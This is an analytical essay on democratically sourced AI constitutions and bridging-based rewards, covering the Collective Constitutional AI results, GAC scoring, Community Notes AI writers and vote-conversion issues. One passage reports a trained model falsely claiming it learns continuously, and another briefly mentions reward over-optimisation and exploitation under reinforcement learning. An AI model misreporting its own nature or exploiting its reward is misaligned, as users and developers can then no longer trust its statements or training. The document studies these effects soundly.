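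The clearest result was on bias. The BBQ test asks questions that do not give enough information to answer them and checks whether the model relies on stereotypes. The Public model had lower bias scores than the Standard model on all nine social dimensions in the test, and lower than Claude Instant 1.2 on six. The improvement was greatest for disability and physical appearance. Huang and colleagues suggest that the public constitution's emphasis on accessibility explains the result for disability. This is plausible because Anthropic's constitution had no such emphasis. Anthropic describes the overall difference as clear but small. The comparison also used only one pair of models, so it is hard to know how much two models with the same constitution would have differed.

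The team then compared the models' answers to opinion surveys with those of different political groups. Both models were somewhat closer to liberals than to conservatives, by about the same margin. Although the Public model's constitution came from a representative sample, its similarity scores were 2 to 3 percentage points lower than the other model's for every group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the Public model declining to give an opinion more often, which fits the repeated calls for impartiality in its constitution. Answering "I can't tell" more often might also explain some of the improvement on BBQ, where that is the right answer when a question doesn't give enough information.

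Sample conversations show the differences better, though two of the researchers wrote the prompts to bring them out. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, the Public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the Standard model said it had no view. The Public model refused to tell a very scary story about death, in line with a principle that favours the least scary response. It also said that it was designed to learn continuously and that more data made it smarter, whereas the Standard model said, more accurately, that it did not learn from new experiences. One public principle favours responses that indicate learning from mistakes, and it seems to have outweighed all the principles about truthfulness here. The voting had not addressed such conflicts, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left the trade-offs to the model.

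None of these tests measured whether the Public model followed its principles. Kyrychenko and colleagues later found that models they trained on a different constitution followed negatively worded principles well but positively worded ones poorly. More than half of the public constitution is positively worded, so some principles with overwhelming support may have had little effect. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which a language model ranks competing models' answers to 40 questions for each of the 75 principles. Running this test on a model trained on the public constitution and on a matched control would show how much the training made the model follow those principles.

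### What the bridging score contributed

Comparison with the Standard model shows the effect of replacing Anthropic's constitution with a public one. Isolating GAC's contribution would require a third model, trained on principles chosen from the same votes by plain agreement. Huang and colleagues did not train one. They published the anonymised votes, so others can work out which principles plain agreement would have chosen, but they did not report how much that list would differ from theirs.

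Ignoring smoothing, with two groups and a cut-off of 0.723, GAC and plain agreement can disagree only about statements with intermediate agreement across all raters. A statement fails if that agreement is low enough and passes if it is high enough, however its support is distributed between the groups.

| Sizes of the two groups | Always fails below | Always passes above |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 85.0% agreement | 86.2% agreement |
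| 70% and 30% | 80.6% | 91.7% |
| 90% and 10% | 75.1% | 97.2% |

When the groups are equal in size, GAC and plain agreement give almost the same results. Once overall agreement passes 86.2%, too few people disagree to bring the GAC below the cut-off, even if they are all in one group. With groups of 70% and 30%, the two methods can differ more. A statement with 98% agreement in the larger group and 65% in the smaller has 88% agreement overall but a GAC of only 0.64, so GAC would drop it and plain agreement would probably keep it.

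The data suggest that there were few such statements. The median GAC was 0.70, which means half the statements had at least 70% estimated agreement in *both* groups. Huang and colleagues also calculated a polarisation index, which is 0 when everyone agrees or everyone disagrees and 1 when the two sides are evenly matched. Its median was 0.25, the value for a statement with, say, 80% agreeing, 5% disagreeing and the rest passing. The index is weaker evidence because it ignores the groups and a small group's opposition would barely affect it.

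Huang and colleagues give two examples of statements that failed for lack of consensus across the groups, both of them seeds written by the team. One put the common good above individual preferences and rights, and the other put individual liberty above collective welfare. The two more or less contradict each other, so probably neither had the support of 85% of all participants. If so, plain agreement would have excluded them too.

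The selection therefore probably depended largely on the height of the cut-off, which came from a count of ideas in Anthropic's document. A bare majority rule would have let in well over half of the 275 statements. GAC added a check that neither group had been outvoted, which has some value even if the list would have looked much the same without it. Testing whether a bridging score produces a *better* constitution would require a subject on which the groups really oppose each other, and three models instead of two.

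### Community Models

CIP later built a version that any group could use without access to a company's training process. The need for that access had been an obstacle the first time, and Anthropic doubted that the team could have trained the models without working very closely with the people who invented Constitutional AI.

CIP's *Community Models* describes a tool that lets members of a community propose and vote on principles in Polis. The principles that score well on GAC become the community's constitution. An existing model then analyses each user's question against the constitution, drafts an answer, evaluates the draft against the principles and revises it. A community can change its constitution and see the effect immediately, but each answer takes several steps, and the underlying model is not trained on the principles.

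Three of the communities that tried it were Sri Lankan journalists, Nigerian digital influencers and the Second Life Project, a group of people returning to society after long prison sentences. The project's members wanted the chatbot to recommend contacting a lawyer before a parole officer, since therapists who work for parole departments can pass on what they hear. CIP thinks a panel of outside experts would probably have missed this. The rule is far more specific than anything in the American constitution, and easier to check.

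All three communities finished their constitutions, but their members used the chatbots little afterwards. CIP gives several reasons. Most people use AI alone, and a personal chatbot already adapts to what its user asks for. People also tended to name abstract values before concrete needs, and the project had no clear plan for getting the chatbots to users. CIP now recommends the method for systems that individuals cannot adjust, such as a school district's AI tutors or a hospital's triage tool.

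That seems right, since everyone who uses such a system is affected by its rules. However, CIP publishes no usage figures and no comparison with an ordinary chatbot, so its explanation is a reasonable guess. The scoring would also work less well in small communities. In an opinion group of five people, unanimous agreement gives a smoothed rate of 0.86, and one dissenter lowers it to 0.71. At the American project's cut-off, that one person could block a principle.

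### Principles without votes

The newer *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) derives principles without voting. It uses people's reasons for preferring one response to another and their general descriptions of how AI should behave. A language model rewrites these as candidate principles, software groups similar candidates, and the model summarises each group. The method then keeps the principles that best predict people's choices. For the general descriptions, which have no choices to predict, it keeps the principles closest in meaning to the rest, as a rough stand-in for consensus.

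Survey respondents preferred the resulting constitution to one that a language model had inferred from choices alone. Models trained on the two constitutions had similar benchmark scores, much as in Anthropic's experiment, but differed in tone and emphasis.

A principle can be typical of what people wrote about a subject even if a whole opinion group would vote against it, so typicality is a poor substitute for agreement. The method looks more useful as a source of candidate principles, which people could then vote on in Polis. Bell and colleagues also found that people stress different things depending on how they are asked. Their reasons for preferring a particular response mostly concerned correctness and directness, while their general descriptions more often mentioned safety, fairness and tone. The 1,002 Americans voted on general rules without seeing examples of a chatbot's behaviour,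 which may partly explain why their constitution is so general. Huang and colleagues list the lack of examples among the things they would change.

### Anthropic's constitution of January 2026

Collective Constitutional AI could use public statements directly in training because Anthropic's own constitution was also a list of short principles. Anthropic replaced that list in January 2026 and now wants to teach the model why it should act in certain ways (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*). *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that one reason for the change was that Claude had struggled to apply the old guidelines to new situations. The public constitution has the same form as those guidelines, so it presumably has the same weakness.

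The new document is 84 pages long, and its main intended reader is Claude, as Mor, Abend and colleagues note in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. Willison (2026) points out that the acknowledgements name fifteen outside contributors who helped to review it, two of them Catholic clergy. Their review is a very different kind of outside input from a vote by 1,002 people.

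Nobody can usefully vote agree or disagree on 84 pages. The public could instead vote on short principles, and Anthropic's writers could add the explanations. But some people might want an AI to respect human autonomy because they distrust AI companies, and others because they dislike being told what to do. Both groups could support the bare principle, but an explanation has to give reasons, and whichever it gives, one group may no longer recognise the principle it voted for. The explanation also has to say what happens when two principles conflict, and a separate score for each principle doesn't help the writers decide that.

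It seems more workable to use the votes to check a finished draft. A team could turn the document's main commitments into short statements, put them to a vote, and revise the passages behind any that scored badly in one of the groups. It could do the same with difficult cases, by showing people what the model would do and asking whether they approve. Short lists of principles may also still be useful outside Anthropic's main models. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) covers only the general-access models, and Anthropic says some of its specialised models do not fully fit it. A hospital or school district that wants a few dozen rules of its own could still choose them much as the 1,002 Americans did.

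## Using the scores as a reward for model responses

Even when every opinion group supports a principle, the model still has to interpret how it applies to a particular response. Developers could instead collect votes on the responses themselves and train the model to produce responses that every group supports. This takes five steps: collect votes on a shared set of responses, find the groups, train a second model to predict votes on new responses, combine the predictions into a bridging score, and train the language model on that score. Researchers have tried most of these steps separately, mainly on statements of common ground and on fact-checking notes, but nobody appears to have published a test of the whole procedure.

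### Votes and groups

In the earlier example, 1,000 raters each cast 100 votes, 20 of them on a common core that determines the groups. That leaves 80,000 votes, enough for 100 on each of 800 responses or ten on each of 8,000. A group with 30% of the raters would supply about 30 votes per response under the first option and about three under the second.

Three votes are far too few to score a response directly, but a prediction model can use them because it learns from many similar responses at once. The model also benefits from seeing more prompts. Spreading the votes over more prompts and responses therefore seems better. Each prompt still needs several responses, because training compares answers to the same prompt. The team also needs a few hundred responses with many votes from every group to check the predictions.

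The responses should come from the model in training or a similar one, and the votes go out of date as training changes how the model writes. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) ran two rounds of data collection and training, and recruited new people for every session. The whole study cost about £46,000.

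The question raters are asked also matters. Bakker and colleagues had people rate AI-written consensus statements for both agreement and quality, on seven-point scales. The researchers secretly left some people's opinions out of the model's input. Those people agreed with the resulting statements about half a point less than the others did, but gave them similar quality ratings. A question about quality would therefore miss much of what divides people. For a chatbot, "Is this an acceptable answer for everyone to get?" might work better than "Do you agree?", since many responses contain no opinion to agree with.

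The team should keep the groups fixed throughout training, because otherwise the same response could earn different rewards at different times. Alternatively, the team could predict votes for individual raters, or for positions on a viewpoint scale, instead of for groups. That would allow regrouping later, but the prediction model would need information about each rater and would have few votes from each.

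### Predicting votes before combining them

The prediction model takes a prompt, a response and an opinion group, and returns the probability that a member of that group would agree. The team fits it to the votes much as it would fit a reward model to comparisons. Most of the votes come from the larger group, so the team may have to weight the smaller group's votes more heavily or pay for more of them.

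There are good reasons to predict the ratings of various types of user before estimating a response's bridging score, as Li and colleagues recommend in their proposal for Community Notes. They advise against the shorter route, which here would be to compute a bridging score for every response with votes and train a model to predict that score.

A score doesn't show how many votes it is based on. In the earlier example, a response with three agree votes from the smaller group scored 0.74, and one with no votes from that group scored 0.47. A model trained on the scores would treat both numbers as certain. Training it on the votes instead would give it three weak pieces of evidence in the first case and none in the second, and it would rely on what the group thought of similar responses.

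A combined score also doesn't show which group objected, since agreement rates of 90% and 40% give the same product as 40% and 90%. Separate predictions for each group distinguish these cases. The team can also compare each group's predictions with fresh votes, and can switch from GAC to the minimum without collecting new data. Bakker and colleagues designed their system so they could change the formula this way after training.

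However, errors in the predicted rates multiply. If the rates for both groups are 10% too high, GAC is 21% too high. A model with good average accuracy can still make such errors, since *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* found that models with comparable accuracy can differ substantially in how well they preserve the overall pattern of opinion.

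The scores also depend on how the team turns predicted probabilities into votes. Suppose every member of a group has a 60% chance of agreeing. If the software assigns each person their most likely vote, it will count the whole group as agreeing. De, Baxter and colleagues (2024) had this problem in *Supernotes* when they simulated Community Notes raters. Taking the most likely rating inflated the scores and left an average error of 0.16 in the note intercept. Drawing each rating at random according to its predicted probability cut the error to 0.09. For GAC, a team can use the predicted probabilities directly as the agreement rates, without drawing votes.

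### What the logarithm of GAC rewards

GAC is a product of agreement rates, so its logarithm is a sum:

log GAC = log a₁ + log a₂ + … + log a_K

Here a₁ is the agreement rate in the first of the K groups, and so on. The slope of log a is 1/a, which is 5 at 20% agreement and 1.25 at 80%. A small gain in a group at 20% therefore counts four times as much as the same gain in a group at 80%. The table starts from a response with 80% support in the larger group and 20% in the smaller.

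| | GAC | log GAC | Gain in log GAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.16 | −1.83 | |
| Larger group rises to 85% | 0.17 | −1.77 | 0.06 |
| Smaller group rises to 25% | 0.20 | −1.61 | 0.22 |

(Five points is not quite a small gain, so the ratio in the table is 3.7.)

Plain GAC favours the smaller group just as strongly here, with gains of 0.04 for the smaller group and 0.01 for the larger. The logarithm changes how much the reward for one group's gain depends on the other groups' rates. A rise from 20% to 25% in the smaller group adds 0.04 to GAC if the larger group is at 80%, but only 0.01 if the larger group is also at 20%. It adds 0.22 to log GAC in both cases. A reward based on the note intercept would favour the smaller group less than either version of GAC. In the earlier example, the intercept followed the average of the two camps' rates, so a one-point gain counted equally in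 either camp.

The same slope magnifies errors. With n votes, the standard error of an agreement rate a is √(a(1 − a)/n), and the error in log a is roughly that divided by a. For 70 voters at 80% and 30 voters at 20%, this gives

| | Error in the rate | Error in its logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 0.048 | 0.06 |
| Smaller group | 0.073 | 0.37 |

The smaller group's rate is only about one and a half times as noisy as the larger group's, but its logarithm is six times as noisy and accounts for 97% of the variance in log GAC. To make the two logarithms equally precise, the team would need 1,120 votes from the smaller group, 16 times as many as from the larger group.

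A single vote can change the score a lot when a group has very few voters. If one of three voters in a small group switches from disagree to agree, the smoothed rate can go from 1/5 to 2/5, which raises log GAC by 0.69. That is almost as large as the 0.74 difference between responses A and B in the earlier examples. If one of the 70 voters in the larger group makes the same switch when 66 already agree, log GAC rises by only 0.015.

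A prediction model reduces this noise by sharing information between responses, but any remaining error in a group's predicted rate still affects the score four times as much at 20% as at 80%. The logarithm also has no lower limit. A fall from 2% to 1% lowers the score as much as a fall from 80% to 40%, although predictions are unlikely to be accurate enough to distinguish 1% from 2% reliably. Polis's smoothing prevents this when rates are calculated from votes. Predicted rates need a floor instead, perhaps 5%, which the team has to choose by judgement.

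### Reranking, labelled pairs or reinforcement learning

The simplest way to use the score is to have the language model write several responses, score them with the prediction model, and show the user the highest-scoring one. This requires no further training of the language model. Bakker and colleagues chose from 16 candidates this way, and cite work in which such reranking did as well as reinforcement learning or better. But generating and scoring all the candidates takes extra computation every time somebody asks a question. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) describes a related method that searches for wording acceptable to the least satisfied person while the model is still writing.

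For direct preference optimisation, the team takes two responses to the same prompt and labels the one with the higher bridging score as better. Only the order counts, so GAC and log GAC give identical labels. A plain label also treats 0.43 against 0.42 as just as clear a win as 0.43 against 0.02. The team can discard close pairs, or it can label pairs at random in the right proportion. If log GAC is the reward, the Bradley-Terry formula gives B's chance of beating A as

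GAC(B) / (GAC(A) + GAC(B)) = 0.43 / (0.20 + 0.43) = 68%

If a team labels B the winner in 68% of copies of this pair, and labels all other pairs by the same method, then in the ideal case it would get the same model as if it had used log GAC as a reward.

Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the score. With log GAC as the reward, the exact solution to "reward minus penalty" multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by GAC to the power 1/β. At β = 1, it is as if the starting model wrote a response, one random member of each group looked at it, and the model tried again until all of them agreed. At β = 0.1, ten random members of each group would all have to agree. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) describes the general solution as pooling opinions by a weighted geometric average, and log GAC gives every opinion group the same weight in that average.

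If the starting model is equally likely to write A and B, the odds of B against A after training are as follows.

| β | Reward is GAC | Reward is log GAC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 to 1 | 2.1 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 9.5 to 1 | About 1,700 to 1 |

A bridging reward can thus magnify a modest difference, much as pooled training does. The two columns also show that a β that suits one form of the score won't suit the other.

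Some algorithms, such as group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), rescale the rewards. In GRPO, the model writes a batch of responses to one prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the batch's mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. (The "group" in the name is this batch, not an opinion group.) *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) points out that adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, therefore has no effect. The logarithm of the geometric mean is log GAC divided by the number of groups, so the two are interchangeable under GRPO. Using log GAC instead of GAC does have an effect, as a batch of four responses shows.

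| GAC | Rescaled GAC | Rescaled log GAC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −1.31 | −1.65 |
| 0.20 | −0.48 | 0.10 |
| 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| 0.60 | 1.36 | 0.93 |

Training pushes hardest towards the best response with plain GAC, and hardest away from the worst with log GAC. With log GAC, it even slightly favours a response that scores only 0.20. Log GAC might therefore suit a chatbot that mainly needs to avoid answers that some group finds unacceptable.

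The rescaling exaggerates small differences when all the responses are about equally good. If their predicted scores are 0.38, 0.40, 0.41 and 0.41, the differences may be only prediction error, yet under log GAC the lowest gets −1.64, nearly the same value as the response at 0.02 in the table. A team could leave out prompts on which the scores barely differ, or skip the division by the standard deviation.

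Reinforcement learning also carries a greater risk of over-optimising the reward. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that GRPO can leave a model unusable, and that the problem is less serious with direct preference optimisation, which only reweights responses already in the data. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) links smaller penalties to more exploitation of the reward, and cites evidence that combining several reward models reduces it. Here that would mean training several prediction models and combining their estimates for each group, for example by taking the lowest.

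Labelled pairs seem like the sensible place to start, because they keep training close to responses that people have voted on and a team can inspect them before training.

### Statements of common ground

Bakker and colleagues at DeepMind carried out an early version of most of these steps with 3,211 participants. People in groups of four or five wrote short opinions on British political questions, such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model drafted consensus statements from the opinions, and a reward model took one person's opinion at a time and predicted how much that person would like each draft.

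The researchers combined the predictions with p-means, the family of scores between the mean and the minimum, applied to individuals instead of opinion groups. In the main test, the system used the mean. Its statements beat those of models that had only received instructions or examples more than 70% of the time. They also beat statements from the same fine-tuned model without the selection step, though selection helped less than fine-tuning did. In 41% of the cases where a question divided a group, at least one draft got at least some agreement from every member.

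The choice of formula made no reliable difference, either to average agreement or to the agreement of the least satisfied person. This weakens the case that a bridging score would change a model's behaviour. Bakker and colleagues suggest that choosing by the mean already favoured statements that took both sides into account. All 16 drafts also came from a model whose task was to find consensus, so few of them may have pleased four people at the expense of the fifth. The formula might matter more for an ordinary chatbot's responses.

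Their reward model was trained on comparisons, which determine only the differences between one person's scores. Adding 1 to all of a person's scores doesn't change that person's predicted choices or which draft has the highest mean, but it can change which draft has the highest minimum or product. Agreement rates computed from votes have a natural zero, so their minimum or product doesn't depend on an arbitrary constant.

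The team's next system, the Habermas Machine, avoids the problem by using rankings. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, converted each person's predicted scores into a ranking of the drafts and held a simulated election. They chose a voting rule under which near-identical drafts cannot split the vote, which is useful when a language model writes all the candidates. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, add that comparing how strongly different people hold their preferences is questionable and may reward those who exaggerate.

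To compare the system with people, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator, with a bonus for statements the group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement over the mediator's 56% of the time. The machine wrote longer statements, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers controlled for length. In tests that removed parts of the system, the simulated election accounted for most of its success. This is encouraging for the approach of predicting people's preferences before combining them.

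The resulting statements came closer to giving each group a fair share of influence than to getting equal support from every group. Before participants wrote critiques, majority and minority views carried weight roughly in proportion to the number of people who held them. Afterwards, minority views carried somewhat more weight. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) looks for a voting rule that would guarantee minorities some influence in every deliberation.

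An election is harder to use as a reward than a score, because the result for one response depends on which others are in the batch. Both projects fine-tuned the writing model on statements people had rated as high quality, and used predicted agreement only to choose among its drafts, not to train it.

### Writing for Community Notes

Community Notes has far more data, from real raters who disagree about real posts. On 91% of posts with proposed notes, no note had gained enough support across viewpoints. De and colleagues wanted to help these posts, so they used a language model to combine each post's existing notes into 100 candidate "Supernotes". A prediction model trained on 2.1 million ratings estimated how a random jury of raters would judge each candidate. It represented each rater by only two numbers, leniency and position on the viewpoint scale. The software calculated a note intercept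 from the simulated ratings and selected the highest-scoring candidate that passed some basic checks.

On past posts, the simulated jury picked the note with the highest real score 70% of the time, ranging from 76% when there were two notes to 49% when there were more than three. In an experiment with 42 Americans, half leaning left and half right, participants preferred the Supernote to the best existing note 75.2% of the time. This slightly overstates the method's advantage, because the researchers only used posts on which their own model expected the Supernote to win. A follow-up with 20 people isolated the scoring step by comparing Supernotes with randomly chosen candidates. Participants preferred the Supernotes 61.5% of the time, so much of the overall advantage probably came from having a language model combine several notes.

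The Supernotes in the main experiment scored lower than predicted. Each had a predicted intercept above 0.40, the threshold for publication, but participants' ratings produced an average of 0.32, compared with 0.24 for the best existing notes. Choosing the top candidate out of 100 tends to select one that the model overrates. But each Supernote had only about five ratings, and the Community Notes algorithm pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero, so it is hard to tell how much of the shortfall was real.

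In June 2025 Li and colleagues proposed using the score in training, which they called reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how various types of user would rate a note, and the system would use those predictions to calculate the expected note intercept, which would be the reward. They expected a model that only maximised this reward to settle on safe, bland notes, so they suggested also rewarding notes that try a new style or angle. They described the whole procedure but did not train a model with it.

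Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, then tested AI-written notes on X itself. From November 2025 to January 2026, their system, built on Grok-4-fast and GPT-5-mini, published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. They compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters. The researchers relied on instructions, such as a request for sources from across the political spectrum, and never trained the writer on the scores. The study therefore tests how well a model can write for a bridging judge, but not the effect of training on one.

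Raters from the left, centre and right all gave the notes a higher share of "helpful" ratings, on average, than human notes, but the gain was uneven. In one version of the analysis, the advantage on the 0-to-1 Community Notes rating scale was 0.098 among neutral raters and 0.095 among left-leaning ones, but only about 0.012 among right-leaning ones. An average across raters would reward this almost as much as an even gain, while the minimum might hardly change.

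On the platform, the AI notes scored 0.25 and the human notes 0.24, a difference that Li and Bakker found was not significant. X published 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones. The AI notes were at a disadvantage, since the system could only write about a post after enough users had flagged it, and its notes typically collected 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes. When the researchers recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored higher, at 0.21 compared with 0.18. Raters were more likely to mark the AI notes as unnecessary, often because the system had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

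### The missing experiment

None of these projects trained a language model on a bridging reward, and no published work from 2026 seems to have done so either. Several come close. *LLUMI* (2026) used direct preference optimisation on 4,390 pairs of Reddit comments, ordered by upvotes minus downvotes, which pools all voters. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the name "reinforcement learning from community feedback", but its feedback consists of citations.

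Other projects aim at political balance or a range of views without using raters' votes as the reward. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), AI judges score how balanced and how helpful a response is, and an unhelpful response gets no reward even if it is balanced. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses GRPO to train models to cover a range of views. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) has simulated lawmakers rate bridging statements, but its preference training teaches a model to ignore instructions inserted into the text. According to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026), X used the phrase "continuous learning from community feedback" to describe a feature in which AI drafts notes and users respond, but this description is not a controlled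 comparison.

The direct test is therefore missing. It would start from one model and one set of votes, and train one copy on a pooled reward and another on log GAC, with everything else equal. A third copy would get no further training, only an instruction to write answers that people with different views can accept, because Li and Bakker's notes did well on instructions alone. New raters from each opinion group would then vote on all three copies' answers to new prompts. If the bridging reward works, the copy trained on log GAC should win more support than the other two in the group that least likes the answers from the pooled-reward copy. The votes would also show how much support it lost in the other groups.

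## Feedback that is not a vote

Training on a bridging score requires votes, but developers mostly have other kinds of feedback, such as comparisons between two responses, ratings on a scale, written complaints, and heart or thumb reactions. A few lines of code can convert any of these into "agree" and "disagree" votes and compute a score, but whether the score is meaningful depends on the assumptions made in the conversion.

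### What a vote matrix assumes

Polis limits people to three answers, recorded as 1, 0 or −1. The Computational Democracy Project's *Votes* explains that this format is intentional and suits the platform's algorithms. Community Notes and Remesh also start from a table of people and items, which Revel and Pénigaud call a "will matrix". A bridging score computed from such a table relies on four assumptions.

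- Raters judge the same items.
- A yes or a no means the same thing whoever gives it.
- Each item raises one issue, so nobody has to accept half of it and reject the other half.
- A judgement does not depend on context, such as what else was on the screen.

Votes in a Polis conversation are fairly comparable because everyone votes on statements from the same list, and Small and colleagues say each statement should ideally express a single position. People may still read a vague statement in different ways, although *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* found no significant link between ambiguity and bridging in four Polis datasets.

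Votes on chatbot responses fit less well, because one response can contain dozens of claims. *Averaging Bias* (2026) examined sentences from summaries that people had marked as faithful to the source. Five AI judges all found at least one unsupported claim in 13.9% of these sentences in one dataset and 9.8% in another. A manual check of ten flagged sentences from each dataset confirmed four in the first and five in the second, so the true rates may be nearer 5%. Even 5% is high for single sentences, and someone who votes yes on a whole page of advice could be approving many more unsupported claims.

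Context also matters more for a chatbot than for a public statement. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) acknowledges that participants in a 2025 survey about the company's models judged differences in behaviour in isolation, so they could, for example, favour allowing erotica without considering children's safety.

Some questions can't be answered with yes or no. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (2025) turned the titles of online debates into statements that people could agree or disagree with, but had to discard many titles, including comparisons such as "Batman or Superman". Preference training also consists largely of comparisons.

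### Comparisons

A comparison can enter the vote matrix as the statement "A is better than B". A rater who picks A counts as agreeing, and one who picks B counts as disagreeing. Each response's win rate in a group then replaces the agreement rate.

Suppose each opinion group follows the Bradley-Terry formula with its own rewards, and let d be a group's reward gap between A and B. The group's win rate for A divided by its win rate for B is exp(d). Multiplying across K groups gives

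(product of A's win rates) / (product of B's win rates) = exp(d₁ + d₂ + … + d_K)

so A has the higher product exactly when the groups' reward gaps add up to more than zero. Every group has the same weight in this sum, whatever its size.

If A wins 90% of comparisons with B in one group and 30% in the other, the gaps are 2.20 and −0.85, which add up to 1.35. A's product is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 and B's is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. A therefore wins easily, although the second group prefers B in 70% of comparisons.

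With only two groups, A wins whenever its two win rates add up to more than 1, and using the minimum instead of the product gives the same winner. Both rules therefore amount to majority rule with the groups treated as equal in size. With three groups, one nearly unanimous group can outweigh two that oppose A by four to one. For example, if A's win rates are 99%, 20% and 20%, its product is about 0.040 and B's is about 0.006, so A wins.

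A group can no longer block a response when the feedback consists of comparisons, because comparisons do not show whether either response is acceptable. The table shows two situations that would produce the same comparisons, with 90% of group 1 preferring A and 70% of group 2 preferring B. The table ignores smoothing.

| | Group 1 accepts A / B | Group 2 accepts A / B | GAC of A | GAC of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
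| Group 2 objects to A | 95% / 90% | 20% / 90% | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Group 2 can live with either | 95% / 90% | 90% / 90% | 0.86 | 0.81 |

A developer should choose B in the first situation and could reasonably choose A in the second, but cannot tell the two situations apart from the comparisons alone.

Forced choices also hide how often people would accept several responses. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysians marked responses as acceptable or not, with three responses to each prompt and three participants judging them. The paper gives the example of asking when Malaysia became independent. Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, which also included Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore, was formed in 1963, so people may accept either year. On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), two or more of the three participants approved of at least two responses, so keeping only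 the most popular response would discard others that most participants accepted.

Chua and colleagues interpret this as evidence that several local or cultural perspectives can be valid at once. The 79% does not show that by itself, because participants accepted 65% of all the responses they saw, and random acceptance at that rate would also have given about 80% of prompts two or more responses with majority support. The participants' written reasons are better evidence, but the paper gives only a few examples. For bridging, it is enough that participants accepted more than one response 70% of the time, when a forced choice would have recorded only one winner.

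When collecting new data, a team should ask raters whether each response is acceptable, and use comparisons only to rank the responses that every group accepts. If that takes too long, raters can compare every response with the same fixed reference, such as a polite refusal. This gives the scores a common zero, though the result depends on the choice of reference.

For old comparisons with rater identities, the most defensible conversion is to fit a reward model for each group and add up the rewards. Taking the product across groups amounts to the same thing, and the team should describe it as equal weighting of groups. The team still has to sort raters into groups, which is hard because raters in ordinary datasets have seldom judged the same pairs. A ranking of nine responses becomes 36 overlapping statements, so one prompt can dominate the grouping unless the team gives those statements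 less weight. Comparisons alone can't support a claim that no group objects to a response.

### Ratings on a scale

A vote records mild and passionate agreement the same way. Small and colleagues planned to let Polis participants mark a statement as important to them, as well as agreeing or disagreeing with it. A rating scale records strength of feeling, but converting ratings into votes loses most of that information, and the cut-off used can determine the result.

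Suppose ten members of a group rate two responses, X and Y, from 1 to 7. Five give X a 5 and five give it a 4. Six give Y a 7 and four give it a 1.

| Ratings that count as agreement | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or higher | 100% | 60% |
| 5 or higher | 50% | 60% |
| 6 or higher | 0% | 60% |

Nobody feels strongly about X, but it looks unanimously popular or completely rejected depending on the cut-off. A cut-off of 5 also treats the four people who hate Y the same as the five who gave X a 4. Averaging avoids the cut-off but hides the opposition to Y, since the mean ratings are 4.5 for X and 4.6 for Y.

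People also use scales differently. Some raters give a 6 to anything competent, while others rarely go above a 4. Subtracting each rater's average corrects for this, but, as with comparisons, it also erases the difference between a rater who likes everything and one who likes nothing. A rater who finds all ten responses acceptable would then count as disagreeing with roughly half of them.

A scale with a meaningful zero is easier to convert to votes. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset that OpenAI released in January 2026, in which about 1,000 people from 19 countries rated criteria for a good response from −10 to 10. A positive rating meant that the model should do what the criterion described, a negative rating meant that it should avoid it, and the size showed how much the participant cared. The sign of each rating is already a vote, and the size can be analyzed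 separately.

On an ordinary rating scale, the team should define the cut-off in words before anyone rates, for example by labelling 5 "acceptable for everyone to get". It can then rescore with neighbouring cut-offs and report whether the winner changes. Converting ratings to votes is unsafe if one opinion group tends to give lower ratings than another because of habit or translation. A response could then appear to lack support in that group even though its members like it as much as everyone else does.

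### What a pass means

Polis lets participants pass on a statement instead of agreeing or disagreeing. In the online discussion *An icon for "pass"?*, a Polis developer explains that people use the button as a catch-all, and that this helps to sharpen the meaning of agree and disagree. In a Dutch test, however, participants were unsure what the option was for and did not feel inclined to use it.

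*Facilitating a Polis Conversation*, notes by an experienced facilitator, gives several good reasons to pass. A statement may mix good and bad ideas, rest on a premise the rater rejects, or be worded too strongly. The facilitator advises people who pass to write a better version or split the statement into simpler ones. A pass can also come from someone who doesn't know, doesn't care or would rather not answer.

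The formulas treat these passes inconsistently. The opinion map scores a pass as 0, halfway between agreeing and disagreeing. Subtracting the column mean then turns a pass on a popular statement with a mean of 0.6 into −0.6, which moves the rater towards the statement's opponents. GAC counts every pass as a disagreement.

Suppose all 30 members of a group vote on two responses. Both get 12 agrees, but the first gets 2 disagrees and 16 passes, and the second gets 18 disagrees.

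| Treatment of passes | First response | Second response |
|---|---|---|
| Count as disagreement (Polis) | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Count as half a vote | 0.54 | 0.41 |
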